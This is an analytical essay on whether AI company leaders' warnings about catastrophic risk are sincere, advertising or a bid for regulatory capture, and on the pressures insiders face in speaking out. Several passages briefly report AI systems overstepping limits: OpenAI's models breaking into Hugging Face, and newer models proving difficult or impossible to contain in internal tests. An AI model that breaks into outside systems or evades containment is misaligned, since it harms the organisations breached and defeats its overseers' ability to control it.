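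Altman has changed his public position most often. In June 2015, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, he said AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. In November 2023, when ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, he told an interviewer that he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". In a September 2024 essay he did not mention extinction, and the only specific drawback he gave was disruption to jobs. A president hostile to AI regulation took office between his two Senate appearances.

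Altman began voicing alarm about AI again in 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He talked to the White House about ways to slow AI down, but Axios reports that his main topic in those meetings was a preview of Astra, OpenAI's next model.

Amodei's public statements about AI risk became more alarming as he gained influence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which he co-wrote, discussed problems such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase and deliberately set extreme scenarios aside. He helped found Anthropic in 2021. In late 2024 he wrote a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to shed a reputation for gloom, but in January 2026 he warned of "real danger" in a 38-page essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed. Quartz wrote that the 2026 essay also read "as a positioning statement".

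On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares went on sale, Amodei wrote that with the right choices people could make the risks "very small". This could be consistent with his earlier warnings, since how grave a danger is can depend on how people handle it. Shareholders would like the change of emphasis, but not the essay's call for stricter rules than he had asked for in June.

Musk and Hassabis have changed their conduct more than their opinions. Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, co-founded OpenAI the next year and started xAI in 2023. Hassabis made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. In February 2025, Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis co-wrote the accompanying blog post, which cited global competition for AI leadership.

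Huang and Zuckerberg ran their companies long before AI became central to the business, and both have mostly played down the danger. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg conceded that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. Meta was spending heavily to build superintelligence at the time.

### The July manifestos

By July 2026, most of these men had published a plan for AI policy, and each plan at least partly suited its author's business.

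| Date | Author | Proposal | Fit with the author's business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July | Hassabis | An industry-funded, federally overseen body tests models before release | Google can easily afford the fees and the tests |
| 24 July | Huang, with other companies | Government protects open-weights models | Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model |
| 27 July | Amodei | Mandatory testing, and tighter controls on chips and distillation | Anthropic sells closed models, which distillation lets rivals imitate, but would have to pass the tests too |
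| 28 July | Zuckerberg | Everyone gets "personal superintelligence" | Meta earns its money from advertising and gains from having billions of users |

Hassabis wanted reviews to be voluntary at first and perhaps later become binding rules on access to the most powerful systems. American stockbrokers already pay for a regulator of this kind, FINRA, which a federal agency oversees. This arrangement gives the regulator money and expertise but also makes it depend on the companies it is supposed to check.

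Huang was the best-known backer of the open-weights letter, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding it. Its 235 signatories included Amazon, the Linux Foundation and OpenAI, which signed a little late. The signatories argued that outsiders cannot see how closed models fail, and that relying on a few providers creates "single points of failure". Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that other companies use to run open models, so they would make money if there were many such models.

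The letter's signatories also defended distillation (training one model on another's output) as a widely used technique that policymakers should not confuse with theft. Three days later Amodei asked for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". He had a security reason to do so, since distillation helps Chinese developers catch up, and a commercial one, since Anthropic's models are among those most worth copying. He also said Anthropic had never called for a ban on open-weights models.

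Altman's position was the hardest to classify. OpenAI sells closed models but signed the open-weights letter, and Altman wanted government, rather than any one company, to control the tools for slowing AI down. That combination offends few people in Washington, which may be part of its appeal to OpenAI, since the company needs political support there.

The match between a leader's proposed remedy and their business is weaker evidence of bad faith than it looks, because people also choose businesses that fit their beliefs. Someone who thinks powerful models are too dangerous to release openly will probably start a company that keeps them closed. A better indicator is how much each proposal could hurt the proposer's own company. Hassabis and Amodei asked for tests that their own models might fail, whereas Huang and Zuckerberg asked for nothing that would restrict Nvidia or Meta.

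### Pachocki's essay

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went further than any of the July manifestos in his 6 September essay "An Alien Mind". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. He wrote that the idea of racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understood the stakes.

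Pachocki's essay was an odd way to advertise, because he was telling customers that OpenAI did not know how to control future models. But OpenAI also promoted its models' power that week. It released GPT-6 Astra three days before the essay, and on the day of the essay it said it had built an "automated research intern". Two days later, it announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

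The essay also did not stop OpenAI from building. Fortune (2026) reports that by 28 August the company had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. OpenAI must have lost something by pausing after the Hugging Face break-in, but Pachocki's phrase "for much longer" left room for it to continue for the time being.

### Three explanations, premise by premise

People who think the leaders are sincere need to explain why anyone would build something that might kill everyone. Their argument usually runs like this:

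1. The leader believes advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. The leader expects somebody to build it anyway.
3. The leader thinks the result will be better if their own company is at the front.
4. So the leader builds it, and warns people about it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supported the second premise in September, when he said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The third premise is more doubtful, because almost every founder can believe it about their own company. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), does not claim to know whether racing more safely than the competition is moral, but he argues that anyone who chooses to do it has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

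The advertising explanation has different premises:

1. A technology that could end the world must be extraordinarily powerful.
2. Investors, customers and recruits are more attracted by the power than frightened by the danger.
3. The leader knows this, and warns for that reason.

Regulatory capture means that rules end up serving the companies they regulate rather than the public. Applied to the warnings, the argument is:

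1. A large company can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than a small one.
2. Public fear makes rules more likely.
3. The leader can steer lawmakers towards rules that hurt rivals more than their own company.
4. The leader warns in order to get those rules.

One person can have all three motives, and a sincere warning may also sell products. But the explanations predict different things about people who have mainly one motive:

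| Explanation | When and where the leader warns | What the leader lobbies for |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Before having anything to sell, and in private as well as in public | Rules that bind the leader's own company |
| Advertising | Around product launches and share sales, mostly in public | Nothing in particular |
| Regulatory capture | When lawmakers are writing rules | Rules that rivals would struggle to meet |

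### What they said before they had products

The best private evidence comes from emails that surfaced in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. The following year Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". At the time, OpenAI had no product to advertise, and there was no serious prospect of regulation for it to steer.

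Altman's email is weaker evidence of sincere fear than it seems, because he was writing to a rich man who was known to fear AI and whose money he wanted. His public post from three months earlier doesn't have this problem. Together, the early statements make it unlikely that the founders invented their fear to sell chatbots. The statements also express an ambition to build AI before a rival did, so being sincere about the danger didn't mean the founders were willing to refrain from building it.

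No explanation of Altman's warnings easily accounts for why he made fewer of them as OpenAI's sales grew. If they were advertising, he should have made more, and if they were sincere, he should have continued unless he had changed his mind. He may have changed it because ChatGPT mostly did as people asked. He may also have noticed that big customers and a friendly administration preferred optimism.

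There is less private evidence about leaders who play down the risk. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes Zuckerberg inviting Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. He may also have thought Musk was wrong, but both men had an interest in what officials believed.

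### Warnings and the share sale

The advertising explanation looks strongest in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was about to go public. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) reports that the *Review* described the company's messaging as a master class in "narrative capture". The *Review*'s examples included a speech in Bangkok in which co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and lawmakers that the singularity, the point at which technology outstrips its makers, had already begun.

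Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* counts more than 90 pages of risk disclosures in the company's prospectus, including "existential risks to humanity". Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, but American companies that sell shares must also disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over ones they leave out. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. The disclosure shows that Anthropic preferred mentioning extinction to risking a lawsuit for omitting it. That is compatible with all three explanations, so the prospectus doesn't settle whether warnings of danger attract investors.

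Anthropic also told investors in its IPO filing that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). A company would have less reason to list its warnings as a threat to its income if they were simply good advertising.

Amodei also passed up a chance to advertise this way. By Soares's account, when Anderson Cooper asked him in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei started talking about what a departing employee had meant. The closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares rightly offers this as evidence of evasiveness, but an executive who used extinction as a sales pitch would have welcomed the question.

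The employee, Jacob Coxon, said his own fears were not a "marketing stunt" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who has left a company has much less reason to advertise for it, but his denial is little evidence about the motives of the people still there.

The companies that would gain most if fear sold AI have mostly avoided talk of extinction, which also counts against the advertising explanation. Satya Nadella, who heads Microsoft, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AI as capable as people. In 2018, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear of an AI overlord overhyped. By late 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and Musk was the only current head of one to have said plainly that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

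This objection does not rule out a narrower version of the argument, in which Anthropic advertises its caution more than the danger. Anthropic is a younger company that sells largely to businesses, and a reputation for taking danger seriously may help it look trustworthy beside bigger rivals, even to customers who dismiss the risk of extinction. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry critically, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself.

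### What the companies lobbied for

Lobbying is a better test of the capture explanation than speeches, because a company has to take a position on a particular text.

| Measure | What it required | Opposition | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022 to 2023 | Strict duties for "high-risk" AI | OpenAI objected to treating general-purpose systems as high-risk | – |
| California's SB 1047, 2024, vetoed | Safety plans, and possible liability, for models costing over $100 million to train | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Musk, and cautiously Anthropic |
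| California's SB 53, 2025, now law | Published safety protocols and reports of serious incidents | Andreessen Horowitz argued against state AI laws in general | Anthropic |
| State audit bills, 2026 | Mandatory audits by outsiders | OpenAI | – |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it should have been ideal for large companies that wanted to use fear against small ones, because its cost threshold exempted almost every start-up. AiNews notes that the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also opposed it. Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered xAI, which is the clearest case here of a leader backing a rule against his own commercial interest.

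Anthropic first asked legislators to remove from SB 1047 a proposed state regulator and any enforcement before a disaster had happened. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Critics say Anthropic gutted the bill, while defenders say the changes gave it a chance of passing that it didn't have before. The governor vetoed it.

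Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, though it would have preferred a federal law. According to the California State Senate, SB 53 requires large companies to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations, with trade secrets removed, and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It creates no new liability for harm. Anthropic already published documents of this kind, so it had to change little to comply.

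A month later David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from most of its requirements, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers. This is a good answer to the charge of crushing start-ups but a weaker one to the charge of shaping rules to suit the industry, since Anthropic had supported the milder SB 53 warmly and the stronger bill only after changes.

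Huang made a similar accusation in 2025, when he said Amodei thought AI was so scary that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei called this an "outrageous lie" and said he had never suggested anything of the kind.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei defended Anthropic's earlier preference for transparency laws. He wrote that nobody could yet tell what form the risks would take, so stricter legislation might have imposed pointless duties while missing the real dangers. He listed New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic had helped to pass. A year earlier, however, Clark had publicly complained that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller companies.

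Of the labs, OpenAI has acted least consistently with its public statements. Altman asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, but documents *Time* obtained the next month showed the company had lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory audits in states including Massachusetts. He said technology companies had a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. OpenAI responds that it is working on safeguards no government has required, such as a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

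The record fits a version of the capture argument in which companies try to keep rules weak, whatever their leaders say about the danger. It contradicts the more dramatic and popular version, in which big companies frighten the public to get strict rules. Kevin Wei and three colleagues found similar worries when they interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that overemphasized certain goals over others. Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named the capture of academic research.

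Those interviews record what informed people suspect, and 17 people can't show how often regulatory capture happens. The interviews are still useful because they make clear that capture doesn't depend on warning about AI's dangers. An executive who tells senators there is nothing to worry about can also end up with rules that suit the company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wrote that government should be able to block dangerous models. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft might make it harder to block such models than it already was.

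To block a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case without deference to its own judgement or the evaluators'. The court would have to weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public, but would not be required to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the least bothersome audits. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

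Hashim thinks this is worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, though he prefers Anthropic's provisions on company security and automated AI research. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which helped organise the employees' statement, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and asked why anyone should trust Anthropic. Amodei replied that the company's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds responsibly at the frontier raises the standard for everyone else.

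*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a more detailed reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legal language, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed protection against abuse, but the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He promised to revise the section on state laws and said its risk thresholds came directly from California law.

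Mowshowitz accepts that officials might abuse such a power. The government had already blocked one Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, in what he calls a terrible, ad hoc fashion. But he thinks the only safe procedure is to take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, and that Anthropic put its business interests ahead of this. Fear of arbitrary officials is a reasonable motive for wanting courts involved, but it doesn't explain wanting self-certified evaluators, which would make things easier for every frontier company, including Anthropic.

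This episode is what one would expect from people who believe their warnings and also run a company. The British politician Darren Jones avoided the question of motive in a letter calling for a treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes him as saying that views ranged from "the end of humanity" to "marketing hype", and that governments must step in either way. That doesn't quite follow, because if the warnings were only hype, the case for a treaty would need other evidence of danger.

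### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale, a group of scientists, lawyers, writers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The three-sentence statement accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. The signatories conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and urge people to oppose what they see as a reckless pursuit of power, excused as benefiting everyone.

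The charges vary in strength:

| Charge | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic races to build what it warns about | The Center for AI Safety says Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage | Anthropic says it has to be at the frontier to raise standards there |
| It "quietly weakened its safety pledges" | In February it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short | It announced the change and defended it in the press |
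| It lobbied for "self-serving regulation" | The leaked draft, and its early requests on SB 1047 | It backed SB 53 and asked for mandatory tests of its own models |
| It uses safety as branding | Its reputation helps it to recruit and sell | Its prospectus lists its safety stance as a business risk |

The word "quietly" is the least fair part, because Anthropic gave its reason openly. When it changed its policy in February, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors were "blazing ahead". That may be a poor reason, since a promise to pause alone is meant to hold even when others don't pause.

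The signatories otherwise hold very different views. Soares thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, while Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed, as did Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the philosophies behind much AI safety work, and Thomas Wolf, co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" except the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good.

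The signatories' shared distrust of Anthropic carries more weight because they come from different camps, but they could have signed for incompatible reasons. Soares may object that Anthropic is building something deadly, and Verdon that it wants to keep something wonderful for itself. Their agreement is therefore very weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Three signatories have won the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, but that does not qualify them to judge a company's lobbying.

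Some signatories have their own interests. Hugging Face benefits if governments don't restrict open models, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI, now runs another AI company. Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI, an Anthropic competitor, in 2023, for a salary of one dollar. But attacking Anthropic may have gone against his interests, because Dustin Moskovitz, a donor to his center, had invested in the company.

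The timing was deliberate, as the statement's preamble mentions the public offering. Publishing on the eve of the sale guaranteed attention from journalists and investors. If the signatories hoped to deter buyers, they failed. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest share offering ever. The statement had about 430 signatures by the evening of 19 November (Frank, 2026, *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*) and more than 1,000 by the 24th.

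The organisers could have been more open about who started the statement. In its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety wrote that it had that day "joined a rare coalition of prominent figures in signing" the statement. Six days later, in the newsletter that Hendrycks co-writes, the center said it had led the statement. Someone who read only the press release would have thought the center had joined a coalition that formed without it.

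The center's role was public. The statement's website gives contact addresses there, and Constantin named it as the organiser within a day. Signatures on an organised statement can be just as sincere as spontaneous ones, and there is no sign that anyone paid or pressured the signatories. But the statement accuses a company of misleading the public about itself, and its own wording made the agreement look more spontaneous than it was.

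Anthropic is not known to have replied directly to the statement, but Amodei's essay of 30 November addresses several of the same complaints, whether or not he had the statement in mind. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that he told readers not to trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because a single company that abandoned it could put the public at risk. He now wanted government to be able to block internal training as well as commercial releases, and outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. He also wanted legal limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

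The essay also announced two steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model help improve future ones, and it had postponed training its next model from November to January to work on security and alignment. A delay like this can lose a company money and perhaps its lead over competitors, which makes the warnings more credible. Outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic lost, because they don't know whether it would have been ready in November.

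Sceptics were not persuaded. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described Amodei as once more asking government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company, and said the proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

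## What insiders report about pressure to speak or keep silent

Employees' accounts are the most direct evidence of preference falsification, the gap between private and public views. Outsiders can compare a chief executive's speeches with the company's lobbying, but only colleagues hear what the executive says at work. These accounts come from people who chose to talk, often as they were leaving, so they don't reliably show what other employees think.

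### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a lot about the dangers of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments about them. They said broad confidentiality agreements stopped employees from raising concerns outside the company. Whistleblower laws didn't help much because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories came from conduct that was not yet illegal.

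The way they signed is some evidence of pressure. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. Thirteen people are too few to establish a rate, but one would expect this pattern if people were afraid of their employer and not just shy of publicity.

They had reason to be afraid. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatened to cancel the vested equity (shares they had already earned) of those who refused. The promise also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, had refused to sign and was prepared to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers* quotes him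 as saying that he left because he "lost hope that they would act responsibly", and his willingness to give up that much money suggests he was sincere.

Those exit terms are better evidence of pressure than any one person's story, because they were part of OpenAI's standard paperwork. They don't show how many former employees had criticisms. But while the terms were in force, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees kept quiet because they were content or because the terms restricted them, so their silence wasn't evidence of approval.

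Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found the signatories' allegations thin. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in that day's *New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had put a new version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later acknowledged that a trial in India had gone ahead without a joint safety board's approval. Platformer noted that the agreements restricting what signatories could say might explain the lack of detail. The letter's vagueness therefore doesn't show whether they had serious evidence.

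### What has changed since

The signatories asked companies for four commitments. OpenAI had already taken steps towards two of them when the letter appeared, and a few more changes followed.

| Request in June 2024 | Progress |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticising the company over risk, and no punishment through vested equity | OpenAI dropped the threat to equity in May 2024, before the letter came out; Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would not use old severance agreements to stop people raising safety concerns |
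| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | OpenAI already had a hotline when the letter came out; California's SB 53 now makes large developers run an anonymous internal channel |
| Freedom to raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stay protected | Still depends on each company |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other channels fail | SB 53 protects reports to managers and officials, but not to the press |

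SB 53, the 2025 law on safety protocols that Anthropic endorsed, protects employees who report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. This addresses one of the signatories' main complaints. But the protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing such dangers, so an engineer who notices something alarming while doing other work may have no protection. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill to protect AI workers more generally.

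People still have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Someone who criticises an AI company may lose friends, references and the chance to work on the most interesting problems in the field. Unvested equity is also a legal and normal reason to stay at a company, and it grew more valuable as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares.

### A resignation and the replies to it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He was 27 and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that the first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's May 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI, where he said safety had come second to "shiny products", had about 6 million.

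In his third post, Coxon claimed that AI executives "express fear privately" but "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". If he is right, the executives have been understating their fear in public, whereas critics of the industry usually suspect them of inventing it to sell products.

Several people still working at Anthropic supported Coxon's account. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more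 than I disagree with him".

Zvi Mowshowitz called the replies a preference cascade, in which one person's honesty makes it safe for others to reveal what they had been hiding. This is only partly convincing, because hundreds of Anthropic employees had already made their concern public by signing the July statement six weeks earlier. In September they mostly revealed how blunt they were willing to be. Readers of the July statement could learn that AI might outrun human control, but not that the head of alignment science thought it could well kill everyone.

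The replies also suggest that Anthropic doesn't silence this kind of talk. Ten weeks before its share sale, Hubinger said something that could have embarrassed the company. But he was agreeing that a danger exists, which Amodei also acknowledges. Anthropic's response to an employee who said publicly that it should stop training models would be a better test of how much dissent it tolerates.

Coxon was not in a good position to know what Anthropic's executives say in private. Reports of how long he worked there range from six weeks to four months, and he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, whose reply appears in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, was surprised that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". The two researchers who called Coxon's account broadly accurate may not have meant to confirm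 what he said about executives.

His motives are less open to doubt. He left before any of his Anthropic equity had vested, and he said he was leaving the industry altogether, so he was not trying to impress a future employer there. He was also fairly careful about what he alleged. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure but, as Stanciuc points out, he didn't call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

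Sceptics noticed that the *Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and that three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, thinks this looks like a coordinated effort by people who share a futurist ideology. The blogger paddo suggests instead that Coxon gave the newspaper his story under embargo, a common practice for announcements. Either way, help with publicity doesn't show that anyone told Coxon what to believe, and it can't explain why Hubinger agreed with him.

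### Two dozen sources

On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares went on sale, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

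Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story, and enough to make it very likely that these arguments were taking place, but it is almost no evidence of how many employees were worried. Andrew Trask's figures from July imply that the two companies had about 15,500 staff between them. The reporter could have found two dozen worried employees whether 1 percent of staff (about 155 people) or half (about 7,750) were afraid of the new models. Some of her sources didn't work at either company. The word "many" is the sources' impression of their colleagues, and worried people probably talk more with other worried people.

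Coxon said that executives were privately afraid, but several employees told Mills that executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks were. Both could be true of different executives, or of one who fears superintelligence in general but trusts this year's model too much. But an outsider who had read only one of these accounts would overestimate how much insiders agree about their bosses.

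The gap between private and public views is narrower than the word "scoop" suggests. Mills quotes Hubinger's public remark that development was quickly becoming too fast "for us to keep safe". Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so had drawbacks. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. But the companies had not said publicly that their own staff were debating whether to release future frontier models at all.

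### Support that stays private

Groups outside the companies can face pressure from funders. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the MisAnthropic Statement, has claimed that some AI safety groups privately supported its attack on Anthropic but feared for their relationships and funding. As the organiser, he has an interest in making support seem wider than the list of signatures. His claim would be much stronger if even one of the groups confirmed it.

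It is plausible, though, that a director who expected to apply for money from people with a stake in Anthropic would hesitate before signing, even if no donor had ever made a threat. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports much of the field, both invested in the company. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that the Center for AI Safety itself got nearly half its operating revenue in 2022 and 2023 from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funds. Anthropic's employees are another possible source of money. The company offered a three-to-one match to early staff who pledged up to half their equity to charity, and after the share sale those pledges could be worth a great deal to safety groups.

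Other funding can reduce this dependence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models before their release, diversified its funding away from Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute had an enormous gift from Vitalik Buterin, so Max Tegmark could sign the statement without worrying much about its budget. But depending on a funder doesn't always keep people quiet. Hendrycks's center attacked Anthropic despite its own history with Open Philanthropy. Some groups that stayed off the list may have thought the statement was unfair.

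### Pressure to sign

The best-documented case of employees feeling pushed to sign something is a letter from OpenAI staff. After the board fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed the letter, threatening to leave unless he came back. One employee told Business Insider that long-serving colleagues with the most money at stake had drafted it, then phoned others late on a Sunday night to urge them to sign. Platformer reported that staff stood to make millions from their equity if OpenAI remained a conventional start-up.

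Those 700 signatures don't show how many people wanted Altman back, how many wanted to protect their shares and how many didn't want to be the only name missing. Public support for him was nearly unanimous, but Verma and Tiku report that senior leaders at OpenAI had privately raised fears of retaliation from him before the board fired him. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

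Pressure to express worry about AI would probably be gentler. At Anthropic, where Coxon thought people understood the stakes well, an employee who says AI might kill everyone is agreeing with senior colleagues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, calls the company's safety culture "relatively strong" though still inadequate. A strong safety culture helps catch mistakes, but it also makes it easier to sign a statement of concern and harder to explain to colleagues why you refused.

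Employers can influence what staff publish without forbidding anything. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) explains why he was changing jobs and mentions that he showed the post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it. He was speaking only for himself, and there is no sign that either organisation asked for changes. Still, people who know that communications staff will read a draft may leave out their harshest criticism.

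OpenAI's attitude probably explains much of the difference in how its staff responded to public statements in 2024 and 2026. No current OpenAI employee signed by name the 2024 Right to Warn letter, which accused AI companies of avoiding oversight. In July 2026, 330 of OpenAI's people signed a call for government action that the company had helped to word, and about three quarters of all signatories gave their names. Signing a text that the company endorses takes less courage than signing one that criticises it, so the 2026 signatures don't show that OpenAI's staff had become braver.

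### Signing without a public name

The people behind the 2023 extinction statement also worried about fear of speaking. TIME quotes them as writing that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about AI's most severe risks. Publishing many prominent names at once, as they did, helps people who will speak if others do, but not people who can't risk being on any list. The sign-up form for *The MisAnthropic Statement* requires a full name, so it doesn't help a supporter who fears losing a grant.

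A better arrangement is for an organiser to check each signer's identity but publish only their employer. A work email address or staff badge would usually be enough proof, though email is risky because the employer may be able to read it. Withholding names removes much of the fear of signing. It also weakens pressure to sign, because a manager can't check whether an employee who claims to have signed really did. The 267 anonymous signatures of July 2026 had some of these advantages, but readers had to trust the organisers' checks. An independent auditor could confirm the count without publishing the names.

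Organisers could also keep all names secret until an agreed number of people had signed. An engineer willing to speak out with 100 colleagues, but not with two, could then sign without the risk of being named in a small group.

Even a perfectly verified list can't show how common a view is. For views people would rather not admit to, survey researchers estimate this with a method called randomised response. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer "yes" whatever they think, and on tails they answer truthfully. A "yes" therefore reveals very little about the person who gave it.

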